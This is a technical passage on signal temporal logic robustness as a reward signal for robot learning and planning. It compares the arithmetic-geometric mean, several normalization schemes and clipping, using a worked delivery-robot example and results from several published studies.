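The main subject of that paper is the arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, which replaces the minimum with an average so that no margin masks the others. Mehdipour and colleagues first normalize every signal to the range from −1 to 1, and they scale the margins to stay in that range too. For an "and" of m margins that are all positive, the AGM robustness is

A(f₁, …, fₘ) = [(1 + f₁) × … × (1 + fₘ)]^(1/m) − 1

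If any margin is 0 or negative, it is

A(f₁, …, fₘ) = [min(f₁, 0) + … + min(fₘ, 0)] / m

The first formula uses a geometric mean, and the second uses an ordinary mean in which every positive margin counts as 0. A surplus on one requirement therefore cannot offset a violation of another, and the measure keeps the correct sign.

Once every requirement holds, increasing one margin can still raise the score substantially. Margins of (0.1, 0.1) score 0.10, while margins of (0.1, 1.0) score √(1.1 × 2) − 1 = 0.48, although the minimum is 0.1 in both cases. An agent can even gain by reducing one margin to increase another. Margins of (0.4, 0.4) score 0.40, but margins of (0.001, 1.0) score 0.41, although the first requirement barely holds.

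Suppose the delivery robot's designer divides clearance by 4 metres and measures battery charge as a fraction, so that both margins lie between 0 and 1.

| d (metres) | Clearance margin (scaled) | Battery margin (fraction) | Minimum | AGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
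| 3.9 | 0.975 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum is highest at 1.14 metres, where the robot arrives with 48.6% charge. The AGM keeps rising until the battery margin is almost gone, then drops from 0.41 to 0 at d = 4, where it switches to the second formula. The routes with the highest AGM are therefore so close to a violation that a slightly weak battery can cause one. Different scale factors would help. If the designer divides the battery margin by its largest value, 40 points, the AGM peaks at 2 metres.

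The AGM also rewards surplus over time. It treats "always" as an "and" over all moments. For an "eventually" that succeeds, it averages the margins over the interval and counts failed moments as 0. A robot that spends one of four time steps inside a region with margin 0.5 scores 0.125, and one that stays for all four scores 0.5. The ordinary maximum gives both 0.5. Mehdipour and colleagues intend this difference and describe the aim as satisfying the condition "as early as possible and for as long as possible". That suits a robot that has to guard a door, but one that only has to drop off a parcel there would score higher by staying longer than it needs to.

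### Learning from averaged margins

Varnai and Dimarogonas also tested the AGM in their experiment with the robot that keeps returning to two regions. The robot starts midway between them, has a top speed of 1, and must reach each within 4 seconds. Their learning algorithm tries random variations of a controller and moves towards those with a lower total of energy used plus a penalty for insufficient robustness. One of the two tempting routes is impossible because the robot would have to cover a distance of 1.11 in one second. They ran each robustness measure 25 times for each strength of hint about the route.

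| Hint | Runs that found a feasible route, minimum | Runs that found a feasible route, AGM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 48% |
| Weak | 100% | 28% |
| Strong | 100% | 92% |

The fall from 48% to 28% is a difference of only five runs and could be chance, but the gap between 28% and 100% is too large to be chance. Varnai and Dimarogonas conjecture that the AGM is "too rewarding" when individual margins increase, so the learner settles on the impossible route. Alternatively, they suggest that their learning algorithm performs poorly when the cost jumps suddenly. The AGM has such jumps, like the one at d = 4 in the delivery example, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

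In either case, this is evidence about how averaging affects the search for a solution. It doesn't show a trained agent accumulating surplus margin, because no predicate margin in the task can exceed 0.2 and the cost penalizes only a lack of robustness. Varnai and Dimarogonas's printed formula for the AGM of violated requirements also averages the positive margins instead of the negative ones. This is probably a misprint, since they list the measure as sound, but if their code contained the same error, the results would be little use as evidence about the AGM.

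The AGM also did better in another small experiment. In *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021) used an optimizer to adjust nine parameters of a simulated robot arm's motion so that it would reach three regions in three time windows. With Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the reward to pick each new trial, 20.0% of trials under the AGM met all the constraints, compared with 12.7% under the minimum. With a second optimizer, the rates were 3.7% and 1.7%. They planned only 60 trials per experiment, so the first difference is only a few trials.

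The AGM had both its best and its worst results on Singh and Saha's walking robots. The humanoid trained with the AGM covered 18.43 metres, almost three times as far as with the minimum, and was safe in all 100 test episodes. The one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker were safe in none, and the walker did not move forward. One possible reason is that averaging reduces the penalty for brief violations. If a robot drops 0.1 below its height limit for one step out of 20, "always" scores −0.1 under the minimum and −0.005 under the AGM.

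But Singh and Saha may have tested a slightly different measure from the one Mehdipour and colleagues defined. For one moment of a hopper run, they report margins of −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90 and an AGM robustness of −2.01. They also say that the AGM can fall below the smallest margin, which is impossible under Mehdipour and colleagues' definition because an average of negative parts is never lower than the lowest of them.

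### Agents that stay safe and never arrive

Training on the minimum can produce agents that stay safe but don't complete their task. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, trained a simulated two-legged walker on rough terrain (the "hardcore" version of a standard benchmark) and a lunar lander that had to avoid an obstacle. When the reward was the robustness of the whole formula, the walker was safe in 98% of test episodes and the lander in 92%, but neither reached its target in any episode.

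The journal version, *HPRS* (2025), extends the comparison from five tasks to eight. Each task has safety requirements, one target and some comfort requirements. For example, a simulated car must never hit the walls and must complete a lap, and it should drive smoothly near the centre of the track. For the robustness reward, Berducci and colleagues joined the requirements with "and" and gave the agent the result once, at the end of the episode.

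*HPRS* compares this with two weighted sums, which score each requirement separately and add the scores. One weights every requirement equally, and the other uses weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort. The paper's own method makes the reward for each requirement depend on how well the agent meets the more important ones. *HPRS* trained ten agents for each reward and task and tested each agent in 50 episodes. In its results below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of episodes that were safe, and the second is the percentage that were safe and reached the target.

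| Task | Whole-formula robustness | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | Berducci and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 31 / 0 | 94 / 90 | 88 / 78 | 92 / 87 |
| Lunar lander | 92 / 0 | 91 / 91 | 94 / 91 | 91 / 91 |
| Walker, flat ground | 96 / 45 | 40 / 40 | 43 / 43 | 96 / 96 |
| Walker, hardcore | 98 / 0 | 7 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 85 / 85 |
| Driving alone | 38 / 32 | 99 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 97 / 73 |
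| Following a car | 94 / 12 | 74 / 73 | 82 / 81 | 100 / 99 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 97 / 0 | 85 / 73 | 94 / 7 | 90 / 90 |
| Humanoid | 99 / 0 | 88 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 99 / 74 |

On four of the eight tasks (the lander, the hardcore walker, the ant and the humanoid), whole-formula robustness produced agents that were safe but never reached the goal. On the cart-pole task, its agents were mostly unsafe as well. The weighted sums did well on some tasks and very badly on others. Changing the weights on the ant task reduced the success rate from 73% to 7%, and the hardcore walker fell constantly with both sums.

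Berducci and colleagues call the safe but useless behaviour "over-conservative" and attribute it to masking. They argue that one dominant requirement can hide the others "even if normalized adequately to the signal domain". Dividing each margin by its range makes the margins comparable, but taking the minimum still keeps only one of them.

The robustness of the whole formula is a minimum, so it cannot be higher than the target margin, which is negative when the agent misses its target. The agent's positive safety margin is then masked, and increasing it would not raise the reward. These results therefore don't support over-satisfaction, in which the agent builds up safety at the expense of the task. A more likely explanation is that early attempts to reach the target ended in crashes that scored worse than staying put. If standing still scores −0.5 and a failed attempt scores −0.8, training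 favours standing still, even though a successful attempt would score above 0.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of masking from that of reward timing. The agents trained on robustness received one number per episode, while Berducci and colleagues' own method gave feedback at every step. Singh and Saha scored the minimum at every step, and their ant and humanoid walked forward, though slowly. This suggests that timing matters, although their robots had to reach a speed rather than a location. Berducci and colleagues also tested a robustness reward that used a sliding window to give more frequent feedback, and it did even worse on most tasks. But it also computed robustness differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate timing either.

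Another possible cause is that robustness depends on history, which hurt the baseline agents of Bozkurt and colleagues. Berducci and colleagues also had to re-implement the competing methods, and they tuned the settings of one of their two learning algorithms on each benchmark's original hand-made reward. No run changed only the timing of the reward or only the treatment of large margins.

### What a large margin is good for

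Extra margin is sometimes useful. By Donzé and Maler's guarantee, a larger robustness means that the signal can contain larger errors without changing the verdict. The extra margin also protects a robot if its simulator was slightly wrong or if an obstacle has moved since the robot chose its route.

Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2026), in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, show how scoring a route by its smallest margin can leave useful extra margin uncounted. Their robot starts in a 0.2-metre gap between two walls and has to reach a goal without touching a moving person. Because the robot begins 0.1 metres from each wall, no route can have a robustness above 0.1. Keeping more than that distance from the person does not raise the score, and in one example the planned route came within 0.13 metres of them. The paper's alternative, robustness-to-go, ignores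 the size of past margins and keeps only whether the condition held. In the same example, it led to a route that stayed 0.79 metres away.

Their robot follows a planner and does not learn. The planner recomputes the route as the robot moves, but always treats the person as stationary, so clearance is the only allowance for the person's movement. They ran each objective 50 times on this task and on a second one, where the robot had to stay inside a moving circle for 20 seconds.

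| Task | Objective | Success rate | Average path (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the circle | Ordinary robustness | 80% | 5.11 |
| | Robustness-to-go | 96% | 5.74 |
| | AGM | 98% | 6.87 |
| Reach the goal, avoid the person | Ordinary robustness | 68% | 6.05 |
| | Robustness-to-go | 74% | 7.25 |
| | AGM | 72% | 7.62 |

In the circle task, robustness-to-go turned 8 of the 10 failures into successes and lengthened the path by 12%. This is decent evidence that the extra margin was worth having. In the other task, it lengthened the path by 20%, and the three additional successes in 50 runs could be due to chance. The path lengths come from successful runs only, so the comparison doesn't cover exactly the same situations.

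The AGM made the paths even longer. In the circle task, its paths were more than a metre longer than those from robustness-to-go, with only one more success. In the task with the person, it kept the robot further from the person on average, but the robot passed closer to the walls at the start. Ordinary robustness in successful runs averaged 0.046 with the AGM and 0.069 with robustness-to-go. The AGM formula encourages this behaviour by letting a large margin in one place offset a small one in another.

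Mehdipour and colleagues tested tolerance of noise more directly. They computed controls for a simulated robot that had to visit two square regions, then added random noise to those controls in 100 simulations. The robot failed its task in 58% of runs with controls from a smooth approximation of the minimum, and in 41% with controls from the AGM. The AGM controls kept the robot in each region for two or three time steps instead of one, so it had more chances to be inside despite the noise. Larger margins were probably not the reason for the lower failure rate, because both sets of controls took the robot through the centre of each region, where the margin is highest.

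Some surplus is therefore valuable, but each addition is worth much less than the last. Suppose the delivery robot's position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If it aims for a clearance margin of 0, it has a 50% chance of passing too close. A margin of 10 centimetres reduces the chance to 16%, 20 centimetres to 2.3%, 30 centimetres to 0.13% and 40 centimetres to 0.003%. Each extra 10 centimetres uses one percentage point of charge. While clearance is the smallest term, each extra 10 centimetres also adds the same 0.1 to the reward, up to 3.64 metres.

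## Normalizing margins by range, data or predicted behaviour

The delivery robot widens its detour to 3.64 metres because its reward treats one metre as equal to one percentage point of charge. Normalization lets the designer set this exchange rate deliberately, by dividing each margin by a scale factor in the same unit. The minimum then compares the resulting unitless numbers. The outcome depends on the source of the scale factors, which can be the physical range of each quantity, recorded runs, or the surplus the designer wants. A more elaborate scheme replaces the margin with an estimate of how likely the condition is to stay true.

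### Dividing by the range

Mehdipour and colleagues argue for normalization with a robot whose position lies between 0 and 10 and whose battery level lies between 0 and 100. The position must exceed 5 and the battery level must exceed 30. At position 6 the position margin is 1, so the robustness is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100. Their remedy is to map each signal onto the interval from −1 to 1 and take half the difference between the value and the threshold. For a predicate of the form "value ≥ threshold", this amounts to

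scaled margin = (value − threshold) / (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

At position 6 and battery level 80, the scaled margins are 0.1 and 0.5.

After normalization, the minimum at position 6 is 0.1 for every battery level from 40 to 100, so the masked zone has shrunk by only nine points. Battery level affects Mehdipour and colleagues' measure, the AGM, mainly because it averages the margins. At position 6, the AGM rises from 0.10 at battery level 40 to 0.37 at level 100.

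The convention is still in use. *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) adopts the same formula and assumes normalized predicates almost throughout.

A common variant divides by the largest possible margin instead of the full span of the signal, so the best possible value of every predicate is 1. In the example, the position margin is then divided by 5 and the battery margin by 70. With the full span, the best possible scaled margins are 0.5 for position and 0.7 for the battery, so the position requirement limits the robustness to 0.5 however full the battery is.

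### One factor, or one for each sign

Most requirements leave more room on one side of the threshold than on the other. In Mehdipour and colleagues' example, the battery margin runs from −30 to 70 and the position margin from −5 to 5. Dividing each by its largest positive margin gives an empty battery a value of −0.43 and a robot at position 0 a value of −1. A designer who wants the worst case to be −1 for both can divide positive battery margins by 70 and negative ones by 30. Both divisors are positive, so the verdict stays correct. But one unit of position then counts as much as 14 battery points when both requirements hold, and 6 when both fail.

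Using separate scaling factors for negative margins can change which requirement the agent works on. At position 3 and battery level 15, the margins are −2 and −15. With one factor for each quantity, the scaled margins are −0.40 and −0.21, so position determines the robustness. Separate factors for negative margins change these values to −0.40 and −0.50, so the battery level determines it instead.

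The choice of normalization matters most when a margin can extend much further on one side of zero than the other. In the simulated arm tasks of Li and colleagues, the hand reaches its goal when it comes within 0.2 of the centre, so the goal margin is at most 0.2, but it starts at −1.8 if the hand starts 2 units away.

| Scale factor for the goal margin | Value at the start | Value at the exact centre |
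|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for both signs | −9 | 1 |
| 1.8 for both signs | −1 | 0.11 |
| 1.8 if negative, 0.2 if positive | −1 | 1 |

If positive and negative margins are both divided by 1.8, a perfect arrival limits the robustness of the whole task to 0.11, so keeping the arm farther from the obstacles than 11% of its largest possible distance doesn't raise the robustness. Separate factors for the two signs remove that limit, but a small movement inside the goal region then changes the value nine times as much as the same movement outside it, although the designer may care far more about getting the hand into the region than about centring it.

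### How a range sets priorities

Suppose the delivery robot can get at most 6 metres from the obstacle in its hall. The largest clearance margin is then 5 metres, and the largest battery margin, with a full battery, is 80 points. Dividing each margin by its largest value makes 16 points count as much as one metre, and the best detour is 1.54 metres. But other values would be equally reasonable choices for the range.

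| Source of the ranges | Clearance | Battery | Best d (metres) | Charge on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margins that the hall and battery allow | 5 m | 80 points | 1.54 | 44.6% |
| Largest clearance margin that the sensor can report | 20 m | 80 points | 2.86 | 31.4% |
| Full span of each signal | 6 m | 100 points | 1.50 | 45.0% |
| Largest margins on this trip that break neither requirement | 4 m | 40 points | 2.00 | 40.0% |

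The detour is 1.32 metres wider in the second row than in the first. An engineer who fits a longer-range sensor and updates the normalization constant to match changes the robot's priorities, even though the obstacle, the battery and both requirements stay the same.

Moving a threshold has a similar effect. If the designer raises the minimum charge from 20% to 40%, the largest battery margin falls from 80 points to 60. Each point of surplus charge then counts for more, so the robot keeps a smaller surplus. It chooses a detour of 0.91 metres, whereas with the old factor of 80 it would choose 0.77 metres and use less charge. A designer who tightens a requirement probably doesn't intend to reduce the margin by which the robot exceeds it. Mehdipour and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because the full span of a signal does not depend on the threshold.

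Ranges also have to cover situations that almost never happen. In *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) examined robustness values that earlier work had defined for German motorway rules. The earlier work had used hand-picked constants to keep each value between −1 and 1. Lin, Li and Althoff computed the values for 1,000 random moments from drone recordings of real traffic. The values for keeping a safe distance from the car in front spanned the full range of 2. The values for two vehicles being in the same lane spanned only 0.47 and stayed close to 0, because the constant had to allow for vehicles very far apart sideways.

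In a minimum, a predicate with values close to 0 will tend to mask one that regularly reaches 1, even though both have the same nominal range.

### Scaling by recorded data

A designer can avoid such extremes by basing the scale on values that occur in practice. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) describes a car whose speed requirement can reach a robustness of 60 while its steering requirement can reach only 1.6. If the reward is the sum of the two, steering contributes at most 1.6 of a possible 61.6. Dividing each robustness by its largest value in a set of good drives would put the two on a similar scale.

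Puranic and colleagues use tanh, a smooth curve that levels off at 1, which limits large values but does not adjust to the data. A speed value of 30 becomes 1.00 and a steering value of 0.8 becomes 0.66, though each is half of its maximum.

The method is unusually sensitive to scale because it derives the requirements' priorities from their robustness values. It ranks the requirements by robustness for each demonstration, then averages the differences over all demonstrations. Requirements near the top of the resulting order get more weight in the reward, and a requirement can reach the top because of the unit it is measured in.

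Scale factors cannot enlarge a margin of 0, as one requirement in their driving simulator shows. The car must keep a safe distance, which the simulator reports as a flag that is 0 when the car is safe and 1 when it is not. The predicate is "flag ≤ 0", so its margin is 0 at best, while the speed margin can reach tens of miles per hour. The distance requirement therefore cannot score above a speed requirement that also holds, however well the driver keeps the distance.

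Puranic and colleagues compared their orderings with those of 146 people who watched the drives. The orderings disagreed on 47.5% of positions on average, compared with 66.0% for random orderings. They also trained a simulated industrial robot to reach a goal among obstacles, using 30 demonstrations, half of which had failed. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials with one learning algorithm and 90% with another, close to the 81% and 93% achieved with an expert's reward. Normalized robustness can evidently support good training, but neither test varied the normalization, so its effect on the results is unknown.

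*Video2STL* takes its scale factors from data. It computes the robustness of each of its short formulas over stretches of successful robot runs, then sets that formula's scale factor to a chosen quantile of the absolute values. The reward divides each robustness value by its formula's scale factor, applies tanh and averages the results.

Scaling a whole formula leaves the margins inside it in their original units. One cube-pushing formula requires the cube to be at the goal and then to become still, so it combines a distance with a measure of motion before the scale factor is applied, and one margin can still mask the other.

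*Video2STL* compared its reward with others on four object-handling tasks. Robots trained with its reward succeeded at some point in 85.8% of episodes and were still successful at the end in 67.0%, compared with 81.5% and 59.5% for the benchmark's own hand-designed reward. This is recent evidence that a reward with data-based scaling can train good policies. But the rewards also differed in their formulas and in a separate bonus for progress, so the gain may have nothing to do with scaling.

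In one of the four tasks, the robot had to set a peg upright, let go and leave it standing. *Video2STL*, which also takes its thresholds from successful runs, set the tolerance at 15.9 degrees from vertical, but the peg tips over beyond 11.8 degrees. A released peg that leans by 14 degrees therefore has a positive margin while it is falling. The robot got the peg upright in 59% of episodes but succeeded in only 5%, and *Video2STL* attributes the difference to this tolerance. A scale factor taken from the same kind of data carries the same risk, because successful runs show what robots did and not how much margin the task needs.

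### Outliers and imitation

Suppose an operator drives the delivery robot ten times. Nine of the drives have clearance margins between 0.4 and 0.8 metres, mostly around 0.6. On the tenth, the operator swings 3 metres wide to let someone pass.

| Scale factors | Clearance | Battery | Best d (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margins in all ten drives | 3 m | 36 points | 1.82 |
| Largest margins without the tenth drive | 0.8 m | 36 points | 0.73 |
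| Medians, with or without the tenth drive | 0.6 m | 34 points | 0.60 |

If the designer divides by the largest value, one unusual drive makes the trained robot's detour two and a half times as wide, whereas the median is unaffected by that drive. *Video2STL* also avoids extreme values when it sets thresholds, typically using the 95th percentile for errors, because a threshold taken from one extreme sample can make an "always" requirement too sensitive to brief deviations.

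The detour in the last row is exactly the one the operator usually made, because scaling by the operator's typical margins makes the robot aim for the typical ratio between them, and on this trip only the operator's typical detour gives that ratio. Data-based scaling is therefore a mild form of imitation. A robot that could drive more efficiently than the operator would increase both margins in proportion. If the operator was nervous and usually left 2 metres, the robot will learn to leave 2 metres as well.

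### Statistics that change during training

Without demonstrations, a designer might use the agent's own runs and update the scale factors during training. The same behaviour then earns different rewards at different times. Suppose the robot wanders at first, so that its typical margins are 2 metres and 10 points. A drive with d = 1 has margins of 1 metre and 30 points and earns min(1/2, 30/10) = 0.5. Later, the typical margins are 0.5 metres and 35 points, and an identical drive earns min(1/0.5, 30/35) = 0.86.

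Many learning algorithms estimate future reward from past reward, and some reuse stored experience for a long time. If the normalizing scale changes with the agent's behaviour, these algorithms would fit their estimates to outdated rewards. Rising reward would also no longer be a sign of progress.

Updated statistics can also lock in whatever the agent already does. If the robot currently drives with d = 3, its typical margins are 3 metres and 10 points, and the reward min(d/3, (40 − 10d)/10) is highest at d = 3. If it currently drives with d = 1, the updated reward is highest at d = 1. The same is true of every detour between 0 and 4 metres, since each maximizes the reward scaled by its own margins and earns exactly 1. The final compromise could then depend on how the robot moved before it had learned anything.

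*Video2STL* avoids both problems by computing its scale factors once, before training.

### Dividing by the surplus the designer wants

The designer most needs to know how much margin is enough, and neither a range nor a set of recordings contains that information. The designer can supply it by dividing each margin by the amount that would be enough. For every predicate, a value of 1 then means the margin is sufficient, 0.5 means it is half of what is sufficient, and 0 means the requirement only just holds.

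The delivery robot needs 0.5 metres of surplus to cover its worst sensor error. Suppose it also needs 10 points of charge to cover an unexpected detour. One metre then counts as much as 20 points, the same rate as with expected measurement errors earlier, so the best d is again 1.33 metres. A longer-range sensor or an unusual drive in the records doesn't change this result, and neither scaling factor depends on a threshold.

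The values are also easier to interpret. At d = 1.33 both scaled margins are 2.67, so the robot has well over twice the desired surplus of each quantity. If the designer raised the minimum charge to 50%, the best achievable value would fall to 0.67. The robot could still meet both requirements, but no detour would leave the desired surplus of both quantities. With range normalization, the designer could not infer this from a value of 0.67.

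Dividing by the required surplus does not stop the agent from exceeding it. Every detour from 0.5 to 3 metres gives a value of at least 1, so any of them should satisfy the designer. The minimum still rewards 1.33 metres most, even if the robot has good reason to take a shorter route.

Choosing these factors takes information that is not in the formula. The designer has to know how wrong the sensors can be, how far the simulator departs from the real robot and how far an obstacle can move before the robot reacts, and has to decide what chance of failure is acceptable. With the battery factor at 10 points, raising the clearance surplus from 20 centimetres to a safer 30 lengthens the detour from 0.67 metres to 0.92. Ahmad writes that selecting a threshold for "sufficient" robustness requires domain expertise and safety analysis.

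A single number may not suit every situation either. Half a metre is plenty at walking pace but very little at 30 kilometres per hour. The designer could make the surplus depend on speed, but would then be building a small model of how the robot stops.

The scheme is weakest for violations. A clearance margin of −0.5 metres and a battery margin of −10 points both become −1, even though the first puts the robot halfway from the permitted distance to a collision and the second means it has arrived with 10% charge. The surplus a designer wants above a threshold doesn't measure the harm of falling below it, so it makes sense to use separate factors for negative margins here.

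A designer who knows the required surplus could instead write it into the formula, as "distance at least 1.5 metres", but a route that passes 1.3 metres away would then count as a violation, although it obeys the original rule. Using a scale factor avoids this because it keeps what is allowed separate from what is comfortable.

### Scoring how long a condition is likely to last

A distance in metres can be a poor guide to danger even with a well-chosen scaling factor. Two cars may both be a metre from the edge of their lane, one driving parallel to it and the other drifting towards it. Their margins are equal, but only the first is likely to be in its lane a second later. Lin and colleagues' model predictive robustness accounts for this difference by estimating how likely a predicate is to keep its current truth value over the near future.

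1. Check whether the predicate is true or false now.
2. Sample 1,000 possible trajectories for the car over the next 1.5 seconds. For each, draw a final speed, sideways position and sideways speed at random, connect the present state to the final one with a smooth curve, and discard any trajectory the car could not drive. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths.
3. At every 0.04-second step, count the share of trajectories in which the predicate has the same truth value as now. The average of these shares is P.
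4. Rescale P with the lowest and highest values in the dataset, using one pair for moments when the predicate is true and another for moments when it is false.
5. Train a regression model to predict the result from the present situation, so that the car does not need to sample trajectories while driving.

For a predicate that is true now, the fourth step is

robustness = (P − lowest P) / (highest P − lowest P)

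and for one that is false now, it is the same expression with a minus sign and the other pair of values. When two cars are in the same lane, P ranges from 0.19 to 0.99 in the data. If the cars stay in the same lane in 80% of the sampled futures, averaged over the steps, the robustness is 0.76. If they are in different lanes, P ranges from 0 to 0.93, and a P of 0.8 gives −0.86.

The fifth step uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value for a new situation by combining the values of known situations, weighting similar ones more heavily. The inputs include the vehicles' sizes and speeds, their distances from lane and road edges, and the gap between the vehicles. If the prediction has the wrong sign, a final correction sets it to about 0.

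The fourth step makes the same change in probability affect the robustness of different predicates by different amounts, even though using probabilities avoids comparing metres with percentage points. When a car is braking abruptly, P only ranges from 0.387 to 0.415 in the data. One percentage point of P therefore changes the robustness of that predicate by 0.35, and that of the same-lane predicate by 0.013. Sampling error makes this worse, because with 1,000 trajectories the standard error of P can reach 1.5 percentage points, more than half of the 2.8-point range for abrupt braking. The regression should smooth out some of that noise.

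### Tests on recorded traffic

Lin and colleagues trained the regression on the motorway recordings, with 12,500 data points for each predicate that involves other vehicles and 3,750 for each of the rest. They held back a fifth of the points for testing. On the test points, the sign of the prediction matched the truth of the predicate with average precision and recall of 0.9999, even before the final correction. Each prediction took less than 5 milliseconds.

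The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because the regression takes the current truth value as an input, so the model mostly has to preserve a sign it already has. The figure also covers only the sign of the prediction, while an optimizer depends on its size.

The researchers then put the robustness of three rules (safe distance, no unnecessary braking and the speed limit) into the cost function of a route planner and ran it on 100 recorded scenes. With the new measure, 88.23% of the planned trajectories had higher robustness than the human driver's, compared with 53.95% for the older measure, which was based on hand-picked constants. The average improvement was similar, at 51.84% with the new measure and 48.08% with the older one.

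Each planner was judged by its own measure, so the two percentages are not on a common scale. The planner could improve on human drivers more consistently by the new measure than by the old one, which is useful in an objective but does not prove that the driving was safer. In an example scene, the older measure also led the planner to brake harder.

### Choices inside the prediction

The sampling distribution and the time horizon are choices too. Lin and colleagues draw the final speed uniformly from within 17.25 metres per second of the current speed, so very hard braking is as likely as steady driving before the check for drivable trajectories. A distribution based on how people drive would give different values of P and could change how two situations rank.

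The horizon determines whether P for a given requirement varies with the robot's state. Suppose the delivery robot samples its next 10 seconds. Near the obstacle, some random movements bring it too close, so P varies with clearance. But no movement can drain the battery from 25% to below 20% in 10 seconds, so P for the battery requirement is 1 at both 25% and 60% charge. The robot would have no reason to save charge until it was nearly too late. Over a horizon of 10 minutes, P would vary with charge, but random movement would probably bring the robot too close to something in almost every sample. The designer could use a different horizon for each requirement, but those horizons would then set the priorities much as scale factors do.

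Lin and colleagues tested a planner, and reinforcement learning would add other difficulties. Computing time is manageable, though. At 4 milliseconds each, predictions for the 3 million training steps that Puranic and colleagues used for one robot would take a little over three hours per predicate, compared with about 30 hours for the training itself.

A more worrying problem is that Gaussian process models of this kind return to their default value, here 0, in situations unlike anything in the data. Recordings of ordinary motorway traffic contain few extreme violations, but an untrained agent produces them constantly. An ordinary violation might have a robustness of −0.8, while a bizarre one absent from the data would have a robustness near 0. The sign correction would not help, because it only changes predictions with the wrong sign. An agent that maximized this reward could therefore learn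 to prefer the bizarre violation.

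## Clipping the margin once a requirement is met

Normalization sets how much each margin counts relative to the others, but the minimum keeps rising after every margin is large enough. With required surpluses of half a metre and 10 percentage points, the delivery robot still got a higher reward for a detour of 1.33 metres than for one of 0.5 metres. Clipping removes this incentive by replacing any margin above an upper limit or below a lower limit with the nearest limit.

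### Three places to cut

Suppose the designer has already divided each margin by the surplus that the robot needs, so that a scaled margin f of 1 means "enough". There are three natural cuts:

- **At zero:** min(f, 0) gives every satisfied requirement a score of 0, so only violations count.
- **At the required surplus:** min(f, 1) rewards the agent up to the surplus the designer asked for and no further.
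- **From below:** max(f, −L) makes every violation worse than L cost the same.

Two-sided clipping combines the last two and keeps every margin between −L and 1.

| Cut | Verdict | Behaviours that tie | Where the learning signal vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At zero | unchanged if 0 counts as satisfied | all that satisfy the formula | wherever the formula holds |
| At the required surplus | unchanged | all that have the full surplus | only beyond the surplus |
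| From below, at −L | unchanged if L is above 0 | all violations worse than L | far from satisfying the formula |

If every scaled margin has the same limit, clipping can make two different behaviours tie but can never reverse their order. Clipping each margin then also gives the same result as clipping only the final robustness, provided the formula contains no "not".

Clipping a predicate's margin before negating it can hide a violation. Suppose the requirement is "not in the kitchen" and the robot is 2 metres inside the kitchen, so the predicate "in the kitchen" has a margin of 2. Clipping that margin at zero gives 0, and changing the sign still gives 0, the same value that a satisfied requirement gets. The designer can avoid this by rewriting the predicate as "outside the kitchen" or by clipping only the final robustness.

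### The robot under each cut

Suppose the delivery robot needs 0.5 metres of extra clearance and, this time, only 5 points of extra charge. Its scaled margins are d/0.5 and (40 − 10d)/5, so its robustness is min(2d, 8 − 2d). The task reward subtracts 0.3 for each metre of detour.

| Robustness term | Detours with the highest robustness term (metres) | Best d after the task cost (metres) | Charge on arrival |
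|---|---|---|---|
| Not clipped | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Clipped at the required surplus | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Clipped at zero | 0 to 4 | 0 | 60% |

Without clipping, each extra metre of detour adds 2 to the robustness and 0.3 to the task cost, so the robot keeps widening its detour until the battery margin becomes the smaller one. If the margin is clipped at the required surplus, every detour from 0.5 to 3.5 metres has the same robustness, so the robot takes the shortest one to minimise the task cost. If it is clipped at zero, minimising the task cost brings the robot to the edge of the forbidden zone.

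The weight does not need fine tuning, since any value between 0 and 2 per metre selects 0.5 metres under the second cut. Above 2, however, the robot drives through the forbidden zone, because a cut from above does not change the penalty for a violation.

Clipping also doesn't eliminate masking. If a wall keeps the robot from reaching its full clearance surplus, the reward still gives the robot little incentive to save charge.

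### What a flat reward gives up

Once the reward is flat, the formula no longer ranks acceptable behaviours. Without a task cost, the robot could settle on any detour from 0.5 to 3.5 metres, depending on its initial policy and what it happened to try during training. The task reward therefore has to account for every difference between acceptable behaviours that still matters.

Clipping at zero also removes any warning before a violation. The robot gets the same reward of 0 with 2 metres of extra clearance as with 1 centimetre. If an obstacle moves slowly towards the robot's usual route, the reward does not change until the robot is already too close, so an agent in training discovers the boundary only by crossing it. People monitoring the system can easily keep track of the margin by recording the unclipped robustness alongside the reward. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control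 Learning*, suggests comparing safety margins in training with those in operation, since a difference may reveal that real conditions differ from the training conditions.

Noise makes the boundary a bad place to be. With the same position error as before (a standard deviation of 10 centimetres), a robot that aims for d = 0 passes too close half the time. Training with the noise helps less than one might hope. Under the cut at zero, an extra metre of clearance is worth 2 only in the runs that would otherwise be violations, so the robot stops adding clearance when

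2 × (chance of a violation) = 0.3

At d = 0.10 metres, the chance of a violation is 15%. If the designer instead clips the margin at the required surplus of half a metre, the robot aims for 0.60 metres. It then has a 15% chance of having less than that surplus, but the chance of an actual violation falls to about one in a billion.

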